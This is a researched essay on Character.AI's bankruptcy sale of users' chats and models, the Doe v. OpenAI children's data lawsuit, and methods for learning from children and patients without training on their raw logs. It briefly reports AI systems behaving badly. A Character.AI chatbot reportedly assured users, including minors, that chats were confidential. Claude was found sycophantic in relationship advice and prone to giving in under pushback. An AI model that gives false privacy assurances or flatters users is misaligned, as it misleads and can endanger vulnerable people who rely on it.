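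Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports that, according to the attorneys general, each chat is linked to the user's profile, and the data includes IP addresses and the risk scores Character.AI gave to users it had flagged. If so, a buyer could often identify people from their profiles alone, without the methods researchers used to re-identify people from masked interviews. The attorneys general also describe minors sharing personal thoughts with characters posing as therapists and physicians. No court has ruled on these claims.

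Users had received conflicting promises. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a court filing by the US Trustee, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies. According to the filing, when asked if conversations were private, the chatbot called itself "a safe, confidential space" and said it would share nothing without permission. The company's privacy policy included the words "we do not sell", but it also allowed the company to transfer personal information if the business changed hands. The US Trustee called the policy "ambiguous".

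Character.AI also reminded users that its characters make things up, so it could argue that nobody should have relied on a character's assurance that a conversation was private. That defence is weak when the user was a 13-year-old who had only the character to ask.

Character.AI states in its own documents that it trains its models on users' interactions and that this data may contain personal information, according to Jones (2026) in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. Kentucky sued the company in January 2026, in what Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes as the first case of its kind by a state. The state alleges that Character.AI failed to get parents' consent for children under 13, used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model, and concealed this.

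### Selling the chats in bankruptcy

US bankruptcy law restricts the sale of identifiable customer data if the privacy policy in force when the company files for bankruptcy prohibits passing the data to outsiders. Either the sale must be consistent with the policy, or the court must approve it after a hearing and the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the judge.

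According to the US Trustee, Character.AI updated its policy on 1 July, about three months before it filed for bankruptcy, while it was "actively seeking to sell its assets". The court could therefore be judging the sale by terms written in 2026, even for someone who joined in 2024. The US Trustee wanted the company to produce earlier versions of the policy and explain how it had told users about the changes. The company argued that its policy already permitted the transfer.

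At the end of October, Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but didn't require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The court later ordered the appointment, and on 18 November the US Trustee named Lucy Thomson. She can advise the court on any sale of accounts, chats or AI assets, but the judge makes the decision.

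The states had already set nine conditions for a sale, but a draft contract filed in early November included none of them, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). On 14 November the company chose an opening bidder called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. The bidder offered $10 million, or less than 50 cents per US account, for the app, the AI models and the chats together.

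Character.AI made promises in the signed contract about users' consent, age checks and minors, but these would lapse once the sale closed, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. The contract also required the court to let the data move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". The buyer made no commitments about privacy or safety after the sale.

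A policy analyst told Smalley in October that a buyer would be bound by the existing privacy policy unless users agreed to changes. That may be true as a general rule, but the signed contract didn't require the buyer to keep the existing protections. Oregon's justice department argued that the buyer wouldn't have to honour requests to delete data (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*). Some state privacy laws might still give users a right to deletion, but a child in a state without such a law would have little to rely on.

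On 20 November, attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale, arguing that state law prohibited the company from selling users' personal information, particularly chats written by minors or containing sensitive data. They wanted the court to exclude at least these chats, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*.

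The company had also tried to keep the buyer's backer secret. The judge accepted the opening bid only on condition that the company name the backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid that Character.ai valued at over $32 million in its 2 December announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). About $24.7 million of that was cash, according to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026). Disney separately won a $20 million deal that includes a permanent licence to some of the company's intellectual property.

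Character.AI denies that the deal is a sale to a data buyer. It says that Smirks and Pangs will keep the platform running, and that user information has to transfer so people can still open their accounts and chat histories. This is reasonable, since an adult who had spent two years writing a story with a character would otherwise lose it.

The company also says that no accounts of under-18 users, "or their associated data", will transfer. If the final terms match the announcement, the states have won much of what they asked for on children's chats, but the wording leaves some of those chats in doubt. Someone who joined at 16 in 2023 is now an adult, so their account may transfer along with the chats they wrote as a minor, which the states' objection explicitly covered. An account with a false age, or a parent's account that a child used, would also look like an adult's. The company didn't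 announce what would happen to the under-18 data left behind, which could remain in storage.

### Models trained on excluded chats

The sale includes the AI models. Excluding a 14-year-old's account from the sale doesn't change a model that has already trained on her chats. The states therefore asked the judge to exclude the models trained on sensitive data as well as the data itself. They cited FTC orders as precedents, including the Kurbo order and one concerning Everalbum, a photo storage company that the FTC accused of misleading users about face recognition.

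| Case | What the government alleged | What happened to the models |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Misled users about face recognition and kept photos from closed accounts | Company had to destroy models built with users' photos or face data |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Collected data from under-13s without proper parental consent | Companies had to destroy models built with it |
| Amazon Alexa, 2023 | Kept children's recordings too long and some transcripts after deletion requests | No order to destroy existing models |

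Jones supports the states and argues for dealing with the models because they may still contain personal information that someone could extract, and because the company may have gained commercially from data it had no right to use.

These reasons need different evidence. Extraction and membership tests could help show whether the models retain anything about particular children, and the experiments described earlier suggest that the results would vary greatly between models and kinds of record. The argument about commercial gain doesn't depend on memorisation. A model that retained nothing about any individual child could still be better at keeping teenagers talking because it had trained on teenagers' chats, and the buyer would then be paying partly for that improvement.

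There are also good arguments for letting a buyer have the models. The earlier orders were settlements with the companies accused of misusing the data, so they don't oblige a bankruptcy judge to withhold models from a buyer. The Kurbo order covered children under 13. Many of Character.AI's registered minors were probably older, and parental consent rules for teenagers are much weaker. Kentucky hasn't yet proved its allegations. Withholding the models could also reduce the sale price, leaving less money for creditors, who might include families with claims against the company.

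The court may not have to choose between selling every model and selling none. According to the states' filings, Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had records showing, in material respects, where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. If the records are good enough, the ombudsman could use them to identify the models trained on minors' chats, and the buyer could then keep the others or retrain from an earlier version. If the records don't distinguish minors from adults, it may be impossible to tell which models the states' request covers.

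Character.AI's announcement of the sale doesn't say whether the company's models were trained on minors' chats, only that the platform will continue under an owner "committed to upholding" its safety standards. Jones points out that nobody has established whether the chats of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old user who died by suicide in 2024, are still in the company's data or were used to train its models. His mother's lawsuit against the company ended in a settlement, so that case won't resolve the question.

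The judge had not approved either deal by 6 December. He was due to hear arguments on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete the sales around the end of the month.

### Doe v. OpenAI

The day after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, a parent using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI in federal court in California on behalf of two children in Hawaii, aged 12 and 16, who had started using ChatGPT earlier in 2026. She wants the case to become a class action for children across the US. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Federal Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026) summarises the complaint.

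The complaint alleges that ChatGPT gets children to disclose their health information, details of their families and friendships, photos and voice recordings. It also alleges that OpenAI compiles a profile of every child and trains its models on what it collects. The company has confirmed that it can train on teenagers' chats by default, so the dispute over training is mainly about whether anyone validly agreed to it.

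According to the complaint, a child can open an account by giving a name, claiming to be at least 13 and clicking "Continue", and OpenAI doesn't contact the parents. The plaintiffs argue that the terms a child accepts are void under California law, which lets minors cancel most contracts they make and treats a few kinds as void from the start. If the court agreed that ChatGPT's terms are void, OpenAI couldn't treat a child's click as permission to train.

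The plaintiffs would still have to show that training without that permission was unlawful or unfair. This may be easier for the 12-year-old, who is young enough for COPPA to apply, but OpenAI could reply that it doesn't allow 12-year-olds to use ChatGPT and didn't know this child's age. No federal law requires a parent's consent for every use of a 16-year-old's data. OpenAI could also point to its parental controls, although parents can't link to an account they don't know about.

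The plaintiffs are seeking an unusual remedy. They want the court to declare the terms void and make OpenAI give up what it gained from the children's data, and they want a stake in the company. There is some precedent for such a stake, since in 2025 a US court approved a settlement that gave a 23% stake in Clearview AI to people whose photos it had collected for face recognition. But a stake has to reflect what the data was worth, and it would be very hard to calculate how much of a chatbot's value came from children's conversations.

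OpenAI hadn't responded in the court documents available on 14 October, and no court had ruled on the claims. The same day, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). These suits don't confirm Doe's allegations, which she will have to prove with her own evidence.

### How such cases come to light

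These cases can't show how often companies misuse vulnerable people's data, because all of them became public through a journalist's investigation, a lawsuit or a bankruptcy. If Character.AI had sold itself privately, its users might never have seen the contract. Companies that handle children's chats carefully also don't appear in court records. Estimating a rate of harm would require auditing a representative sample of companies, including those nobody has accused of anything.

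The cases also don't show that anyone re-identified a person from masked conversations. The text lines were criticized for what they promised people and what they used the conversations for, while Kurbo, Amazon and Character.AI held data that was already linked to accounts.

The Shout and Character.AI cases show how easily an organisation can change the conditions under which people spoke. Shout deleted its promise before researchers used the conversations, and Character.AI revised its policy while looking for a buyer. A parent who agrees to training therefore has to consider who might own the company in five years. By then she may be able to have her child's account deleted, but she would probably need a regulator or a court to do anything about a model trained on the child's conversations.

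## Ways to learn from these users without training on their raw logs

A developer that never trains on a child's chats won't have to work out later how to remove them from a model. But it still has to learn what children, disabled people and patients need. Several methods fall between using all of these people's logs and ignoring their needs. They differ in how much personal data they use, what they have improved so far and whom they leave out.

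### Replies written by clinicians

In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the work covered psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. The company used tests, user research and real conversations to find failures, and wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped, for example by writing ideal replies to mental health prompts or rating replies from different models.

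Such conversations are hard to find because they are rare. OpenAI estimated that one message in 10,000 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these messages and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. In a million messages, it would find 90 of the 100 real cases and raise about 1,000 false alarms. A developer looking for people in crisis therefore also has to examine many other people's conversations.

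Rare messages can still come from many people. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly users, so that share is about 1.2 million people a week.

OpenAI measured the update in three ways:

| Subject | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Acceptable replies in automated tests, August → October version of GPT-5 | Estimated fall in inadequate replies in real use |
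|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% | 27% → 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% → 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% → 97% | 80% |

The automated tests probably overstate the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built its tests around cases its existing models handled badly, and a new model would probably do better on some of those by chance. The estimates from real use avoid this problem but rely on OpenAI's own definition of a good reply.

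Clinicians didn't always agree on that definition. Two of them gave the same verdict on a reply 71% to 77% of the time. If half the replies were bad, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would be only about 0.4 to 0.5.

OpenAI made other changes too, such as sending some sensitive conversations to safer models, so the results don't show how much the clinicians' writing contributed. It reported no separate results for teenagers or disabled people. It also didn't say whether the prompts the clinicians answered came from users. If a clinician writes a new reply to a patient's real message, the patient's words may still end up in the training set. Clinicians can avoid this by inventing the message too, but then they can cover only the situations they think of.

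Better crisis responses may also require more personal data while someone is using the chatbot. Clinicians later advised OpenAI on "safety summaries", including when to create them and how long ChatGPT should consider earlier context. These summaries could help someone whose danger becomes clear only over several conversations, but they require keeping a note about that person's state of mind.

### Analysing chats that nobody reads

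A developer can also use software to look for failures across millions of conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for this, since renamed Anthropic Insights. A model summarises each chat, leaving out private details, and software groups similar summaries. The system drops groups with too few chats or accounts, describes the rest, and removes any description that still contains private information. Analysts see the descriptions and counts, but not the chats.

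The system costs about $49 for 100,000 conversations. In a test on 19,476 invented chats, it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) shows how such an analysis can lead to training without adding the analysed chats to the training data. The company found about 38,000 conversations, out of a million, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships. It was also more likely to give in when users pushed back, for instance by criticising its first answer or adding a lot of one-sided detail.

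Anthropic used these patterns to invent conversations about relationships. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's published principles. The next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when people asked about relationships. Anthropic also changed other things and makes no claim about how much the invented conversations helped.

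Anthropic tested the new model on parts of real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. Users had shared these by pressing the feedback button, so the test left out everyone who never presses it. Some who pressed it may not have realised that a thumbs-up sends Anthropic the whole conversation.

Clio's privacy rules make it miss small groups. Suppose one in every 50,000 chats comes from a child asking about skipping an infusion. A sample of 250,000 would contain about five such chats, and a system that required at least 50 per group would drop them. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour, even when the consequences are serious.

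It can also report problems that don't exist. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if an analyst asks what went wrong in every chat, Claude will report a problem every time. In its example, Claude infers from a request for book recommendations that the user dislikes running. Anthropic let three outside research groups use the system and found that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations.

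The privacy protections aren't guaranteed to work either. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed, using a local copy of Clio and invented chats, that such systems can leak medical details, though much less often in large samples. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results of Anthropic's outside studies and couldn't. Their audit covered those published results, not Anthropic's other uses of Clio. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it switches off the minimum group sizes and can trace results to individual accounts, though only a few authorised staff may see those results.

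Differential privacy can provide a mathematical guarantee. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, add noise when their system groups and counts conversations. It describes each group using only common keywords from a fixed list, so the model writing the description never sees a chat. They checked how many of the topics found by a simplified copy of Clio also appeared in Urania's results. The table adds up the privacy settings they used at each stage:

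| Total ε | Topics found |
|---|---|
| No privacy noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

Liu and colleagues suspect that the private version systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, but they couldn't tell which. Rare kinds seem most likely.

A much larger sample may help. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million Gemini conversations about images and found roughly 800 groups, with a total ε of at most 0.04. Urania's guarantee covers one conversation rather than one person, but with ε this low, even 40 conversations from Ellie could change the probability of any result by a factor of only about 5 (e¹·⁶), ignoring δ. However, the study described popular uses of image tools and dropped every group with fewer than 50 conversations.

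*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google analyzes transcripts from its Recorder app. Phones encrypt transcripts from users who have turned on a sharing setting and send them to a sealed part of a server that Google can't look into. A model there sorts the transcripts by topic, and only totals with random noise added are released. This gives each person's data as a whole differential privacy with ε = 1. Outsiders can check the published code, although the hardware has known weaknesses.

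Totals can also hide people who belong to two groups at once. *SHIP* (2026) notes that privacy-preserving methods for discovering new categories mostly count one attribute at a time. A developer might learn that 3% of chats come from children and 4% concern a chronic illness, but not how many come from chronically ill children like Ellie.

### Synthetic notes and conversations

Synthetic data is text that a model generates to resemble real records, but it can leak those records if the model trained on them. *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (2025) tested this by planting five invented secrets, such as names and addresses, in the training notes. Without differential privacy, three of the five reappeared in the synthetic notes. Each secret was repeated 100 times in the test, so a detail a patient mentioned once would be less likely to reappear.

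Adding differential privacy did little to make the synthetic notes less realistic, though no version scored high on realism. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable from real notes, the private versions scored between 0.35 and 0.44, and the version without it scored 0.37.

People have trouble judging whether synthetic clinical notes are realistic. Reviewers of *LusoClin* (2026), a collection of such notes in European Portuguese, thought most of them were synthetic, but they also thought two-thirds of the real notes in a comparison collection were synthetic. They found nonsense or medical errors in some of the synthetic notes, though many made medical sense. The study concludes that the collection can supplement real records but not fully replace them.

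Anthropic's synthetic relationship conversations should carry less risk because they were based on general patterns, not individual chats. But if a developer asks a model for "a 12-year-old lighthouse keeper with Crohn's disease who wants to skip an infusion", the result is Ellie's chat reworded. Synthetic data also leaves out people whose needs the developer doesn't know about and the model can't describe.

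### Simulated children and patients

Researchers can also have a model play the user, which lets them test how a chatbot handles dangerous conversations without putting a real child through them. *LLM Safety for Children* (2025) used 560 simulated children and adults to test six models in conversations of up to five turns. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) checked its simulated children against statistics on children's language and had experts assess them.

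Simply telling a model to act like a child doesn't work well. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) gave six models a test that fifth-graders, who are about 10 or 11, had taken. The children averaged 69%, while the simulated children averaged between 96% and 99%. By the study's measure, random guessing matched the real children's results more closely than any of the models. GPT-5.4 was further off than the older GPT-4o mini, so more capable models don't necessarily simulate children better.

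Models imitating children don't write like them either. *Can Large Language Models (LLMs) Describe Pictures Like Children?* (2025) found that models told to imitate children spelled everything correctly and differed from real children in vocabulary, sentence length and meaning. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites interviews with teachers who had tutored simulated students. The teachers said the students' language was always too complex and that the students showed little emotional response.

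A simulated Ellie might therefore ask clearly about the risks of a missed dose, understand the six paragraphs and thank the chatbot for them. A developer that relied on this simulation would conclude that the first reply was fine.

Simulated patients can mislead in the same way. Bean and colleagues also had language models play the users in their experiment on medical advice, but the simulated users' results didn't predict where the real people failed. Developers can use simulations to find replies that would be dangerous for any child, but not to find out what a real child will understand.

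### Collections made for the purpose

Developers can also ask people to contribute data for a stated use. For disordered speech, volunteers' recordings have substantially reduced recognition errors. The Speech Accessibility Project, which collects such recordings, pays its contributors.

Consent alone doesn't make a collection safe to publish. AI agents identified some of the scientists whose interviews Anthropic released in 2025, even though they had agreed to take part. For interviews after 23 March 2026, Anthropic says it may share responses with outside researchers or journalists, depending on what participants choose during the session. It may also analyse several interviews from the same person together, which makes the data more useful but the person easier to identify.

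Collecting questions written for the purpose by children with Crohn's disease could avoid much of this. A clinic might invite Ellie to write down questions she would ask a chatbot, using a made-up name and school. Someone would explain to her in plain words how the developer would use her questions. Her mother would give permission, and Ellie could refuse. An adult with an intellectual disability could be given the same explanation with a supporter of their choice present.

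The organisers could then wait, say, eight weeks before any training, so that Ellie has time to reread what she wrote and take it back. This is far easier than removing it from a trained model. She should be able to keep her payment if she withdraws, so that she doesn't lose money by changing her mind. The payment should also be small enough that a family short of money could comfortably turn it down.

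A patient organisation could hold the data and license it for one purpose. PXE International, which two parents founded in 1995 after their children were diagnosed with a rare genetic disease, built a collection of blood and tissue samples and set the terms on which researchers could use them. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected recordings to train a Māori speech recogniser and limits their use to projects that benefit Māori. Both show that a community can supply data and keep control of it, although neither collection contains chatbot logs. A licence for chats would also have to specify what happens to the data, and to models trained on it, if the developer is sold or goes bankrupt.

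It matters who runs such an organisation, because a charity led by parents might approve a use of autistic people's conversations that many autistic adults would oppose. The UN's disability committee distinguishes organisations run by disabled people from those run for them by others.

Purpose-made collections still miss people who are too ill, tired or distrustful to volunteer. They are especially bad at capturing a crisis as it happens, because nobody should recruit anyone during one. People could donate old conversations after they recover, but this would leave out those who never recovered or can't bear to reread what they wrote.

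### Training on the person's device

In federated learning, a phone downloads a model, trains it briefly on data stored on the phone and sends back the changes to the model's weights. A server combines the changes from many phones. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) report in *Federated Learning in Practice* that such systems have grown to millions of devices and that Google, Apple and Meta use them in products.

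The raw data stays on the phone, but the finished model can still memorise some of it. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023), by researchers at Apple, therefore argues for further protection. One option is for each phone to add noise before sending anything. People then don't have to trust the server, but the noise adds up. If 10,000 phones each add as much noise as a trusted server would add once, the error in the total is about 100 times as large (the square root of 10,000).

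Google has since moved away from keeping the data on the phone. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones upload encrypted data to sealed servers, which can run only programs that a policy attached to the data allows. Google's Android keyboard now trains faster and predicts more accurately, with stronger privacy guarantees that outsiders can verify. But users have to trust the hardware and whoever checks the code.

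Keyboards suit this method because the user supplies the right answer by typing the next word. When a phone wrongly transcribes a man's slurred speech, it has no record of what he said unless he corrects the text, which may be difficult for him. A crisis conversation provides even less to learn from, because the phone has no record of what a good reply would have been. The method also leaves out people without a suitable phone, and a shared tablet like Ellie's mother's would mix two people's data.

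Most chatbots run on the company's servers, so the company already has the conversations. Federated learning can't undo that.

### Why a ban on training isn't a ban on looking

Most of these methods still need some real conversations. OpenAI used them to find failures and measure improvement, and Anthropic used them to design its invented conversations and test the result. Lagzdin and Ramage note that synthetic data may not represent real use accurately. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* gives the example of suggested replies that people ignore because, though correct, they are socially awkward. A developer might never notice this without learning what people do with the suggestions.

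A developer barred from training on children's chats could still count the chats in which children misunderstood a medical answer. Banning analysis too would protect privacy better, but the developer might then learn about the problem only when a child came to harm. Analysis uses personal data, so under European law the developer needs a legal ground for it even if no person reads the chats.

Testing a model on real chats also passes on a little information about them. If a developer tries eight versions on the same chats and releases the best, that choice carries at most three bits of information about the chats (2³ = 8). Identifying Ellie in a city of 500,000 takes about 19 bits. Training on the chats is not limited to so few bits.

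Companies could ask for separate consent to training, automated counting and reading by staff. A teenager might accept the first two and refuse the third because she minds a stranger reading about her illness more than a computer counting it. One setting now often covers more than one of these uses.

### Which method suits which need

The best method depends mainly on who can supply the right answer. Speakers can supply it for their own speech, but a person in a psychotic episode may not be able to say what reply would help.

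| Need | Where training examples could come from | How to check them in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising children's or disordered speech | Paid volunteers' recordings | Everyday speech from people who agree to transcription, scored by group |
| Responding to a crisis | Clinicians, with advice from people who have been through one | Automated counts, plus clinicians reading a small sample |
| Explaining something to a child | Teachers and children's nurses | Supervised tests with real children |
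| Describing photos for blind people | Blind volunteers' photos and questions | Asking the volunteers whether they could use the description |
| Answering questions about a rare illness | Medical guidance and a collection that patients control | Review by specialists and patients |

A children's nurse could write the reply to Ellie's question, and a few children with Crohn's disease could say whether they understood it. The developer would first have to know that children ask about skipping infusions, but it could learn this without searching anyone's chats, from nurses and families who have heard the question many times. Logs are harder to replace when the chatbot itself causes the problem, for example by dropping its warnings after a child complains, because a nurse may never have seen that happen.
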